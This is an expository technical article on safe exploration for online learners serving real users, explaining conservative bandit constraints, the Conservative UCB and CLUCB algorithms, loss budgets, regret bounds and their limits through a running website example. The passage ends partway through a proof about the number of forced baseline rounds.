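# Safe exploration guarantees for online learners acting on real users

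## Learning on live users and what a safety guarantee states

An online learner is a system that updates its behaviour from the responses of the users it is serving. News sites, shops and advertising platforms use online learners to choose headlines, prices and ads, and researchers have studied them since the 1930s as a way to assign treatments in medical trials. The system learns by trying actions on people, so its mistakes can harm them. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to limit that harm and to prove the limit in advance. A typical result bounds how far the learner can fall short of the policy it is replacing, and gives the probability that the bound fails.

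*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex. Every click on its website earns a small sum, and its engineers have refined the page over years. The manager suspects that other content would earn more and wants a learning algorithm to find it. But Zonlex depends on the income from those clicks and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Standard algorithms experiment heavily at the start, so they could exceed that limit.

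The usual industry remedy is an A/B test, which sends a small share of visitors, say 10%, to the alternatives. This caps the loss because the other 90% still see the old page. But when two pages differ only slightly, the test may need a very long time to show which is better, and a manager who stops it early gives up the improvement it was meant to find.

### Why the learner has to try uncertain actions

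The field's terms fit the website well, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as a running example. Reward is the number the learner tries to maximize, here 1 if the visitor clicks on a headline and 0 if not. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "show the sports headline to 90% of visitors and the finance headline to the rest". The baseline policy is the existing, trusted one. Zonlex's current page is the simplest kind of baseline, a single fixed action or "default arm" ("arm" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits").

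A bandit is a learning problem in which the learner picks one action per round and observes only that action's outcome. For example, a news site that shows a visitor a sports headline gets no data on whether she would have clicked on a finance headline. In a contextual bandit, the learner first observes some information about the user, such as her location or device, and can use it to choose the action.

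A learner finds out nothing about actions it doesn't try, so always picking the action that looks best so far can go badly wrong. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, for a higher average of 3/4. The learner tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher observed average. With probability 1/4, the better action gives 0 on its first trial. Its observed average is then 0, below the other action's 1/2, so the learner never tries it again and loses an average of 1/4 per round forever. An unlucky run a few rounds later can have the same effect. To avoid this, the learner has to keep trying actions that currently look worse.

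An online learner tries its exploratory actions on real users. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, observe that patients who get the inferior treatment in a trial bear the burden of exploration, while later patients benefit. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes how this conflicts with the doctor's obligation to treat each patient as well as possible. Showing someone a poor headline matters much less, but it also burdens one user for the benefit of later ones.

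The standard measure of this cost is regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. If $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best action and $\mu(a_t)$ that of the action taken in round $t$, regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

If a site's best headline draws 6 clicks per 100 visitors, and the site shows 10,000 visitors a headline that draws 5 per 100, the site's regret is 100 clicks.

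Good algorithms come with proofs that regret grows slowly, but these proofs don't guarantee that early losses stay within the manager's limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable worst-case regret with ten actions is about $\sqrt{10t}$ after $t$ rounds. If the baseline earns 0.5 per round, a 10% limit allows a total loss of $0.05t$. The regret bound drops below that only after round 4,000, so the learner could be over its limit the whole time before then without contradicting the proof.

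### How fast uncertainty shrinks

Any guarantee about a learner depends on what can be inferred from the data at a given moment. The basic tool is the confidence interval, a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with high probability. Its lower end is called the lower confidence bound. If the interval for a headline's click rate is 4% to 8%, the lower confidence bound is 4%.

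The failure probability δ is the maximum chance, set in advance, that a guarantee fails. With δ = 0.01, losses may exceed their limit in at most one run of the learner in a hundred on average, and the guarantee does not bound how far they exceed it in that run.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a learner that runs for $T$ rounds, Slivkins uses an interval that extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

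on either side of the average of $n$ observations. Take $T$ = 10,000 and a headline on which half of its viewers have clicked. After 100 showings the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.93, which is close to knowing nothing. After 400 it runs from 0.29 to 0.71, and after 1,600 from 0.39 to 0.61. Halving the width takes four times the data. To pin the click rate down to within one percentage point either way would take about 184,000 showings, some eighteen times the visits available.

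These intervals are wide because they have to hold for every action and every round at once, with a failure probability of at most $2/T^2$, here two in a hundred million. An operator who checks one headline once, and accepts a 5% chance of error, can use a margin of 0.14 after 100 showings instead of 0.43. One drawback of a strong guarantee is therefore that it requires more observations, which exposes more users to the uncertain period.

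### Four questions that fix what a guarantee means

A guarantee that "the learner loses at most 10%" is definite only if it specifies the quantity being limited, the period covered, whether the limit applies to expected or realised outcomes, and which users it averages over. Two systems that differ on these points can both meet a 10% limit and treat their users very differently.

A safety guarantee has to state which quantity it limits. The manager of Zonlex limits the loss of reward, measured in clicks compared with the old page. Another option is to record harm separately as a cost signal, such as complaints or adverse reactions to a drug, and cap it regardless of what happens to reward. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes both as constraints added to the learner's objective, and contrasts them with a third approach that includes harm in the reward, so that a disaster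 counts as a very large negative reward.

They also point out that nearly all of the theory assumes errors are recoverable, typically because the loss in any single round has a fixed maximum. A limit on total reward relies on this assumption, since it lets a gain in one round make up for a loss in another. The assumption is reasonable for clicks but not for a fatal surgical mistake.

**Over what time.** Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round for 1,000 rounds and the permitted loss is 10%, so the learner must end with at least 450. A learner that earns nothing for the first 100 rounds and matches the baseline afterwards finishes on exactly 450 and passes. Zonlex would have run out of cash by then. Hence the manager's insistence on "any given point in time", which leads to the conservative constraint:

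$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every round } t,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean reward of the default arm and α, the loss fraction, is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose. Here α = 0.1.

This constraint prevents disastrous losses early on but allows them later. A learner that matches the baseline for 900 rounds and then earns nothing for 100 satisfies it throughout, because the reward from the earlier rounds offsets the later losses. A stage-wise constraint prevents this by applying to each round separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action to have an expected reward of at least $(1-\alpha)$ times that of the baseline's action in the same round. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) describes the consequence as "no free exploration", meaning that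 the learner cannot use good rounds to offset a risky one.

Comparing learners only by their final regret can favor one that was below the permitted level early on. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) reports simulations in which learners work from users' preferences between two items. One unconstrained learner started at 86% of the baseline's total and on average stayed below the permitted level for about the first 190 of 10,000 rounds. Its constrained counterpart never fell below the baseline's total on average, but incurred 2.69 times the regret over the whole run.

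Wu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, limiting only the final total forces about as much regret as a limit at every round, up to a logarithmic factor. The looser requirement does help in their simulations. A method that respects only the final limit explores early and does well on regret, but doing so breaks the limit in the early rounds.

**Expected or realised rewards.** The constraint above uses mean rewards, so it ignores chance variation in the clicks. If a page has a true click rate of 5%, 1,000 visitors produce 50 clicks on average, but about one time in five they produce fewer than 45. Even the old page, left unchanged, would therefore often fall more than 10% below its own average. Wu and colleagues also give a version with realised rewards, which compares the clicks the learner got with the clicks the default page would have got in the same rounds. Nobody observes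 the second number for visitors who saw something else. A bound on means still leaves the company exposed to bad luck, because its revenue depends on realised clicks.

The word "expected" leaves open whether the constraint on mean rewards holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run or only on average across possible runs. The average guarantee is much weaker on any one run. A learner that earns 100% of the baseline in half of its runs and 80% in the other half meets a 10% loss limit on average but exceeds it in half of its runs. Because rewards are never negative, a high-probability guarantee implies an average one with a slightly looser limit. For example, a learner that keeps losses to about 9.1% with probability 0.99 has an average loss of at most 10%, even if it earns nothing in the remaining runs.

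A policy can satisfy a limit on average loss even when one group of users bears the entire loss. Suppose 90% of visitors belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the baseline earns 0.5 from each visitor. A new policy that earns the same from A but nothing from B averages 0.45 per visitor, which just meets a 10% limit on loss relative to the baseline. Checking the limit every round helps only if the learner's context identifies the visitor's group, because otherwise an action's expected reward is itself an average over both groups.

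Exploration can fall mostly on one group even when nobody intends it. In an example from Baek and Farias, group A can receive action 1 or 2, group B can receive action 1 or 3, and action 1 is the worst. Someone must try action 1 often enough to establish that. If the mean rewards were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, each trial of action 1 would lower expected reward by 0.1 for a member of A and by 0.4 for a member of B. Running every trial on A minimizes the total loss, so A bears all of it while B still benefits from the results. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, policies with the lowest total regret leave at least one group no better off than if the learner had served that group alone. In their case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, dividing exploration more evenly raised total regret only slightly.

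### Checking actions and checking updates

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two safety problems. In the online problem, the algorithm learns while it interacts with real users, and someone must control its exploration as it learns. In the offline problem, the algorithm learns from a batch of existing data, and the company must decide whether the result is good enough to deploy.

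In the online case, the check happens before each action. The learner may change after every user, so there is no final policy to inspect, and the check must rely on the data available at that moment. In the offline case, the check happens before each new policy is released. Users encounter only policies that have passed, and behaviour stays fixed between releases, which also gives an operator time to review it.

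Conservative bandits, beginning with Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB, check actions and limit losses relative to the baseline. Constrained bandits also check actions, but limit a cost signal instead. Safe policy improvement releases an update only if it passes a safety test on data held back from training. For the usual form of each method, the answers to the four questions are as follows.

| Method | Check before | Quantity | Time | Outcomes | Averaged over |
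|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandits | each action | reward, against the baseline | running total at every round; each round in stage-wise versions | expected, except with probability δ | all users served so far |
| Constrained bandits | each action | separate cost signal | each round or the whole run | usually expected | users in that round or run |
| Safe policy improvement | each release | reward, against a performance floor | the policy's average once released | expected, except with probability δ | the population the data represent |

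A safety test must estimate how a new policy would perform before anyone has used it. Off-policy evaluation makes this estimate from data that another policy collected. This avoids testing the new policy on users, but the data contain no responses to actions the old policy never took, such as clicks on a headline it never showed. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) finds that, for this reason, policies learned from logs in the usual way are too conservative and fail to discover good new items.

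## Conservative bandits and the loss budget

A learner under the conservative constraint can pay for its experiments out of the default arm's income. Each round on the default arm earns slightly more than the constraint requires, and the learner can save the excess and spend it later on an arm that may turn out to be worse. Wu and colleagues track these savings as a budget. With $K$ alternatives to the default arm, the exploration budget after $t$ rounds is

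$$B_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$

The conservative constraint holds as long as the budget $B_t$ never falls below zero. A round on the default arm adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, and a round on any arm with a mean below $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it.

The learner can't compute $B_t$, because the mean rewards of the alternatives are unknown. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate of the budget and explores only when that estimate is large enough to cover the loss from exploring.

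### How Conservative UCB chooses an arm

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The standard UCB algorithm computes a confidence interval for each arm and plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. An arm can have a high upper end because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it, so this optimistic rule leads the learner to try both promising and unfamiliar arms. Conservative UCB keeps the rule and adds a check. In each round the learner does the following:

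1. It computes a confidence interval for each alternative. If the lower end is negative, it uses zero instead, since mean rewards are never negative. For the default arm, whose mean it already knows, both ends equal $\mu_0$.
2. It takes the arm with the highest upper bound as its candidate.
3. It computes a pessimistic budget, in which every past pull, and the pull it is considering, counts only for the lower bound of the arm in question.
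4. If this budget is zero or more, it plays the candidate.
5. Otherwise it plays the default arm.

If $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has played arm $i$ before round $t$, $\lambda_i$ is that arm's current lower bound and $j$ is the candidate, the pessimistic budget is

$$\xi_t = \sum_{i=0}^{K} N_i \lambda_i + \lambda_j - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$

Because the formula uses current lower bounds, old pulls gain value as evidence comes in. A pull that counted for nothing in round 10 may count for 0.3 in round 5,000, and the learner can then use the difference to explore. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, simulated a related problem in which the learner predicts rewards from features of each action. When the only earlier data came from the baseline, a learner that fixed each action's value when it took the action had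 to fall back on the baseline in 91.8% of rounds, compared with 12.1% for a learner that revalued past actions.

### Why the limit holds at every round

The proof rests on one condition, that every confidence interval contains the true mean at every round. After $n$ pulls of an arm, the interval extends $\sqrt{\psi(n)/n}$ on either side of the observed average, and the simplest choice that Wu and colleagues give for $\psi$ is

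$$\psi(n) = 2\log\frac{K n^3}{\delta}.$$

The $n^3$ makes the chance of an error shrink quickly as pulls accumulate, so the chances over all arms and rounds add up to a small total. Wu and colleagues put that total at δ, but a direct sum over both ends of each interval gives about 2.4δ. An operator who wants a failure probability of δ should therefore divide δ by 2.4 before using the formula. This widens the intervals only slightly.

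Suppose all the intervals contain the true means. Then no lower bound exceeds its true mean, so the pessimistic budget never exceeds the true one. If the learner plays its candidate, the pessimistic budget is at least zero, so the true budget is too. If it plays the default arm, the true budget rises by $\alpha\mu_0$. The true budget starts at zero and neither choice can make it negative, so the constraint holds at every round.

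Because this argument does not depend on how the learner picks its candidate, an operator could replace the optimistic rule with any other and the constraint would still hold, although regret might be much worse.

The fallback is harder to change. One reviewer asked why the learner doesn't play the most promising arm among those that pass the check. Wu and colleagues say they tried this, in a reply published by the machine-learning conference ICML. It respects the constraint, but it may not build up enough budget to explore the other arms. Falling back on the arm with the highest lower bound does work, because with high probability it adds at least $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget. They recommend this version in practice, but it improves worst-case regret by at most a constant factor.

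### A worked example

Wu and colleagues simulate a default arm with mean 0.5 and four alternatives with means 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.45 per round, so each round on the default arm adds 0.05 to the budget.

The learner has no data on an untried arm, so its lower bound on the arm's reward is zero, and a pull could fall 0.45 short of the reward required for that round. Nine default rounds build up exactly this much surplus. In round 10, the learner has 4.5 from the default arm, a guaranteed reward of zero from the new arm, and a required total of 4.5. The pessimistic budget is therefore zero, and the learner explores for the first time.

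With δ = 0.0001 and the simple formula for $\psi$, the margin after one pull is 4.6, which is too large to be useful for a mean between 0 and 1. The lower bound therefore stays at zero, and the next pull also requires nine default rounds. If the observed average of the best arm is 0.6, its lower bound first exceeds zero after 142 pulls, when the margin drops to 0.599. The table shows this arm, assuming its observed average stays at 0.6.

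| Pulls of the 0.6 arm | Lower bound | Total taken from the pessimistic budget | Default rounds needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 142 | 0.001 | 64 | 1,275 |
| 825 | 0.327 | 101 | 2,030 |
| 3,085 | 0.450 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.513 | adds 626 | 0 |

The total budget used peaks at about 825 pulls. After that, the rising lower bound increases the credited value of earlier pulls faster than new pulls use up the budget. At 3,085 pulls, the lower bound on the arm's mean reward reaches 0.45, and the arm starts adding to the budget for exploring other arms.

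The learner also has to test the three worse arms. If every observed average equals the true mean, the algorithm plays the default arm in nine of every ten rounds for about the first 3,600 rounds. In total it plays the default arm about 11,500 times, the last near round 15,300. Real runs would vary, but these figures show roughly how slowly a learner with no prior data can explore under a 10% loss limit.

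Much of the delay comes from the simple interval. Wu and colleagues also derive a narrower one, whose $\psi$ grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of pulls. With that interval, the best arm's lower bound exceeds zero after 48 pulls instead of 142.

### What the constraint costs in regret

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint and has a regret after $T$ rounds of

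$$O\!\left(\sqrt{TKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}\right),$$

where $L = \psi(T)$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, and the O hides constant factors. An ordinary UCB algorithm already has regret of the order of the first term. The second term is the price of the constraint. It is inversely proportional to $\alpha\mu_0$, the amount that each default round saves, so halving the permitted loss doubles it.

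The worked example shows where the second term comes from. The learner plays the default arm only when its pessimistic budget is too low, so the number of default rounds is at most about the largest total the alternatives take from that budget, divided by $\alpha\mu_0$. A good arm eventually stops reducing the budget, as in the table, because the learner gathers enough evidence that it is good. The optimistic rule stops choosing a bad arm once its upper bound falls below that of a better arm. The total each arm takes from the budget therefore grows only logarithmically with time.

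An obvious alternative is to save first and explore later. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. The learner plays only the default arm until its savings cover the worst-case regret of UCB for the entire run, and then switches to UCB for good. The worst-case regret of this approach is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\mu_0}\sqrt{TK\log\frac{\log T}{\delta}}.$$

Here the constraint multiplies the main term instead of adding a separate one. In the example, $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 20. If the hidden constant in UCB's regret bound is 1, BudgetFirst would need about 13,500 default rounds before exploring in a run of 10,000 rounds, so it would never explore. In a run of a million rounds, it would need about 138,000. Conservative UCB avoids this wait because it needs only enough budget to cover the next pull.

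The price also depends on the arms. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the mean of the best arm and that of arm $i$, with $\Delta_0$ for the default. Write $m_i$ for the larger of $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_0-\Delta_i$. Apart from a small term that doesn't grow with $T$, the extra regret is at most

$$\frac{6L\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\left(\frac{1}{m_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{m_K}\right).$$

If the default arm is nearly the best, $\Delta_0$ is small and extra rounds on it add little regret. If the alternatives are clearly bad, the learner rules them out quickly. A strict limit therefore adds the least regret for a company whose old page is already close to the best available, but that company also has the least to gain from learning.

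The constants in this bound are very loose. In the example, always playing the default arm gives a regret of 0.1 per round. The proven bound for Conservative UCB, with the simple interval, guarantees a lower average regret per round only after about 350,000 rounds, yet in the idealised run above the learner is slightly ahead of the default-only policy by round 15,300. The theorem is a good guide to how regret changes with α, but it predicts the amount of regret poorly.

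Two variants barely change the extra regret from the safety limit. If the learner also has to estimate the default arm's mean, the constant 6 in the formula becomes 7. If the manager wants the limit to hold on average across runs, the learner can set δ to $1/T$ and tighten α slightly, from 10% to 9.991% in a run of 10,000 rounds.

Cheng points out that a learner estimating the baseline can easily count the same uncertainty twice, by comparing a low estimate of the candidate with a high estimate of the baseline. Suppose the confidence interval for the baseline runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the candidate is the baseline itself. With α = 0.1, this comparison gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the learner would reject the candidate as too risky even though it performs exactly as well as the baseline. Wu and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the rounds in which the learner played the baseline,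 then applying the high estimate only to the remaining rounds.

### The price that no algorithm can avoid

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Take any algorithm whose expected total reward is at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 T$ at the end of the run, whatever the means of the alternatives. Provided the run is long enough, there is some set of means for which its expected regret is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\}.$$

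In the worst case, the constraint adds regret of at least order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ for any algorithm. Conservative UCB matches this lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The problem is hard when there may be a slightly better arm among slightly worse ones. Suppose the manager allows a loss of only 0.1% over 10,000 rounds. With a default mean of 0.5, the total permitted loss is 5. Each of four alternatives probably earns 0.3, but one of them might earn 0.7. If the rewards are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, the learner has to try each arm at least about six times to tell these possibilities apart. If all four turn out to be worse, those roughly 25 pulls lose 0.2 each, which uses up the entire allowance. A learner that explores less to stay within the limit may miss an arm that would have earned an extra 2,000 over the run. For these numbers, the theorem guarantees a regret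 of at least 155 for some set of means.

At a 10% limit, the lower bound's first term, which comes from the constraint, is only 1.6 in the worked example. This is far below the second term of 28, which applies even to learners without a constraint. With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the constraint term is larger only when the manager allows a loss of less than about 0.6%. For looser limits, the theorem does not establish how much of Conservative UCB's extra regret is necessary.

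An earlier result from *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) explains why the added regret has this form. If an algorithm's worst-case regret relative to one arm is at most $B$, then its worst-case regret relative to some other arm must be at least of the order of $TK/B$. The conservative constraint caps the shortfall against the default arm at $\alpha\mu_0 T$, and substituting this for $B$ gives $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$. The lower bound of Wu and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because it applies even to a learner that knows the default arm's mean in advance.

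Lattimore calls his result "elegant, but disappointing", because the trade-off nearly disappears when the learner sees the reward of every arm in every round. With that much feedback, a learner can keep its shortfall against one favoured arm below a fixed constant while doing hardly any worse against the others. The trade-off is therefore a result of bandit feedback. Zonlex can find out how a new page performs only by showing it to visitors who would otherwise have seen the old one.

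### Rewards that follow no fixed pattern

So far, we have assumed that each arm has a fixed mean. In the adversarial setting, the rewards of the alternatives can follow any sequence, even one designed by an opponent who knows the algorithm and wants to defeat it. Wu and colleagues assume only that these rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the default arm always gives a reward of exactly $\mu_0$.

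In the adversarial setting, the learner can't rely on confidence intervals because past rewards don't reliably predict future ones. It adds up the rewards it has received and assumes the next round will yield zero reward. If the total would still meet the constraint after that round, the learner uses a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. Otherwise, it plays the default arm. The constraint holds with certainty because the check doesn't use estimates.

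However, the constraint now adds more regret, of order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, where $L$ is again a logarithmic factor. In the example, the factor of 20 becomes 400. The learner can no longer prove that an arm is good and use its gains to offset losses from the others, so it must rely solely on the algorithm's general regret bound. Suppose that bound is $10\sqrt{t}$. The permitted loss, $0.05t$, reaches it at round 40,000. If the manager halves the permitted loss, this takes four times as long, until round 160,000.

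Wu and colleagues couldn't say whether the higher regret is due to their algorithm, their analysis or the problem. Later work suggests that the choice of baseline matters. According to *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), Müller and colleagues (2025) kept the expected loss against the baseline below a constant in the adversarial setting, with regret close to the usual square root of $T$. Their result requires a baseline policy that plays every action with positive probability. The learner therefore gets information about the alternatives even while following the baseline, which it wouldn't with a single default arm.

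### Simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated data with the five means from the worked example, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point on their graphs. In one experiment they fixed the run at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. In the other they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the run length up to 100,000 rounds. Both experiments compared Conservative UCB with ordinary UCB, BudgetFirst and Unbalanced MOSS. Unbalanced MOSS, from Lattimore's paper, is the method mentioned earlier that respects only the final limit and so can explore early.

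Unbalanced MOSS resembles UCB but subtracts a fixed penalty from each arm's upper bound, and the operator favours an arm by giving it a smaller penalty. With Wu and colleagues' settings, the penalty in a run of 10,000 rounds at α = 0.1 is 0.014 for the default arm and 0.028 for each alternative. This makes the learner favour the default arm over the whole run, but the algorithm never checks the running total. It tries every arm once at the start, and a single early pull of an arm with mean 0.4 can put the learner below the required 0.45 per round.

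Conservative UCB's regret rises as α approaches zero. At α = 0.1, its average regret per round starts well above that of ordinary UCB but nearly matches it in long runs, as the theory predicts, because its extra regret grows only logarithmically. Having to estimate the default arm's mean makes little difference.

These experiments check the theory but are weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform on a real website. They use one set of mean rewards, which never change, and a default arm only slightly worse than the best. The graphs show only regret, so readers can't tell from them how often or how badly the unconstrained algorithms broke the limit.

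In later simulations in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), the exploration budget of ordinary UCB went below zero, while algorithms that had to respect the limit at every round stayed above zero but had some extra regret. A version that had to respect the limit only at certain checkpoints could go below zero between them. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* tests learners that work from preferences between pairs of items. In one setting, the constrained learner had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart and never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's total, while staying with the baseline throughout led to 3.5 times the constrained learner's regret. The constraint added the most regret when limits were strict and there were many items. With looser limits, one of the constrained learners did as well as the unconstrained version or better.

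### What the constraint permits

The permitted loss is a percentage of the old page's total reward, so it grows for as long as the learner runs. With a default mean of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner may be 500 reward units behind the old page after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 behind after a million. Zonlex's manager may have meant a fixed limit instead, since a company with a fixed cash reserve can only survive a fixed total loss.

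*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* studies a stricter limit, in which the expected loss against the baseline may grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This allowance increases by half between round 10,000 and round one million. This version again relies on a baseline that gives every arm some coverage.

A learner that beats the default arm builds up an even larger budget, so the constraint lets it treat later users worse if it has served earlier users well. Suppose it finds the arm with mean 0.6 and plays it for 750,000 rounds, each of which adds 0.15 to the budget, for a total of 112,500. It could then play an action that earns nothing for 250,000 rounds, at 0.45 per round, and end exactly on the limit. That is two and a half times as many such rounds as the constraint would allow a learner that had only matched the default arm.

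Conservative UCB wouldn't normally do this. If the means stay fixed and the confidence intervals hold, it plays an arm with a gap of $\Delta_i$ at most $4L/\Delta_i^2 + 1$ times. Over a million rounds, that limits each arm with mean 0.4 to about 10,400 pulls. But this protection comes from the algorithm's reward maximization, not from its safety check, which would pass almost any action when the budget has a large surplus. The check also compares the learner with an outdated standard if the default arm's performance changes over time.

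Work on related constraints has run into the same problem. In *SHPRR* (2026), a learner must identify the best arm while limiting its loss against a baseline. It can stop this loss from growing by repeatedly pulling a high-reward arm, so the limit alone would let it sample forever, and the problem needs a separate cap on the number of pulls. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, study a requirement that each arm earn a minimum revenue over the whole run. They note that a learner can meet it while repeatedly falling short and then making up the difference, which would be unacceptable in a clinical trial. Their measure of violation therefore adds up the shortfalls and ignores the surpluses. In the example above, such a measure would record a violation of 112,500 for the last 250,000 rounds, regardless of how well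 the learner did before.

The budget also applies to mean rewards, not realised ones. In a review that ICML published, one reviewer objected that if the manager needs a certain amount of cash, the constraint should apply to the cash that actually comes in. Wu and colleagues defended their choice by arguing that means measure the algorithm's skill without the noise, and that the manager has already accepted the noise, since the old page's revenue fluctuates too.

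Their second reason is more convincing late in a run than early on. If each visitor to the old page clicks with probability 0.5, the number of clicks after 100 visitors has a standard deviation of 5, which equals the permitted loss. After 10,000 visitors the standard deviation is 50 and the permitted loss is 500, so chance alone almost never causes a breach. The difference between mean and realised rewards therefore matters most at the start, when the learner has the least data and the company has the smallest reserve. They reply that a limit on realised rewards adds regret of the order of $\Delta_0 L/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2020) later developed algorithms that enforce such a limit with certainty.

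## Conservative exploration with user contexts and sequences of actions

Conservative UCB keeps a separate estimate for each arm, which is enough when one page is best for every user. If the best page depends on the user, the learner would need an estimate for every combination of page and user, and most of those would start with no data. To explore within a budget, the learner has to apply what it learns from one user to others.

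Kazerouni and colleagues use a linear reward model. Each pairing of a user with an action is described by a feature vector $\phi$, a list of $d$ numbers. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, written $\langle\theta^*,\phi\rangle$, and the unknown weights $\theta^*$ are the same for everyone. Suppose a news site describes a visitor by the shares of her past reading that went to sport and to politics, and the weights for some headline are 0.6 and 0.2. A visitor who reads only sport clicks with probability 0.6, and one who splits her reading evenly between the two clicks with probability 0.4. With these weights, the site can predict the second visitor's click probability even if it has never served anyone like her.

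The baseline policy can now choose a different action for each user, so the conservative constraint compares two sums:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_{b_s} \quad \text{for every round } t,$$

where $r_{a_s}$ and $r_{b_s}$ are the expected rewards of the learner's action and the baseline's action for the user in round $s$.

The amount an experiment can take from the budget now depends on the user. With α = 0.1, an action that might earn nothing takes up to 0.72 from the budget if the baseline would have earned 0.8 from that user, but only up to 0.18 if it would have earned 0.2. When the budget is small, the check therefore lets the learner experiment first on the users whom the baseline serves badly.

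### The confidence ellipsoid

In place of one interval per arm, the learner keeps a set of weight vectors that are consistent with the data. It first computes an estimate $\hat\theta$ by least squares, with a small penalty λ on large weights. The set then contains every θ close enough to that estimate:

$$\mathcal{C} = \left\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V(\theta-\hat\theta)} \le \beta\right\}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \phi_s\phi_s^\top.$$

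The matrix $V$ records how much data the learner has in each direction, and the set is an ellipsoid that is narrow in well-explored directions and wide in others. The radius β grows slowly with the amount of data and is set so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ in every round.

The predicted reward for any feature vector $\phi$ has a margin of error of $\pm\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi}$. Suppose the site has shown the headline to 400 visitors who read only sport and 24 who read only politics, with λ = 1 and β = 3. The margin is 0.15 for another sport reader and 0.6 for another politics reader. It is 0.31 for a visitor who splits her time evenly between the two, even though the site has never seen such a visitor.

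### Checking the worst parameter

Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm, CLUCB, first finds the optimistic action, the one with the highest reward under any θ in the ellipsoid. It plays this action only if the constraint would still hold under the worst θ in the ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{s\in \mathcal{B}} r_{b_s} + \min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}}\Big\langle\theta,\ \phi_t+\sum_{s\in \mathcal{O}}\phi_s\Big\rangle \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_{b_s}.$$

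Here $\mathcal{B}$ contains the past rounds in which the algorithm played the baseline, $\mathcal{O}$ contains those in which it played the optimistic action, and $\phi_t$ describes the action it is considering. If the inequality fails, it plays the baseline. As with Conservative UCB, the constraint holds as long as the confidence set contains the true parameter $\theta^*$.

The check takes one minimum over the total for all exploratory rounds, so it is less pessimistic than adding up a separate worst case for each round. If only the weight vectors (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) remain plausible, and the learner has served one sport reader and one politics reader, the worst case for each reader is 0.2, which adds up to 0.4. But both vectors give a total of 0.8, so the learner can safely count 0.8.

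The check uses the baseline's expected rewards, which Kazerouni and colleagues assume the company can estimate well from its own records. Those records don't determine $\theta^*$, because they cover only the actions the baseline took and so may constrain the weights in just a few directions.

### Why the forced baseline rounds stop

CLUCB has to play the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. The proof looks at the last round in which the check failed. Let $n$ be the number of baseline rounds before it and $m$ the number of optimistic actions up to then, including the rejected one. Let $r_l$ be the lowest reward the baseline earns from any user and $\Delta_l$ the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline's. Since the check failed,

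$$\alpha r_l\, n \le -(\Delta_l+\alpha r_l)\,m + 8d(B\sqrt{\lambda}+\sigma)\sqrt{m}\,\log\frac{2mD^2}{\lambda\delta},$$

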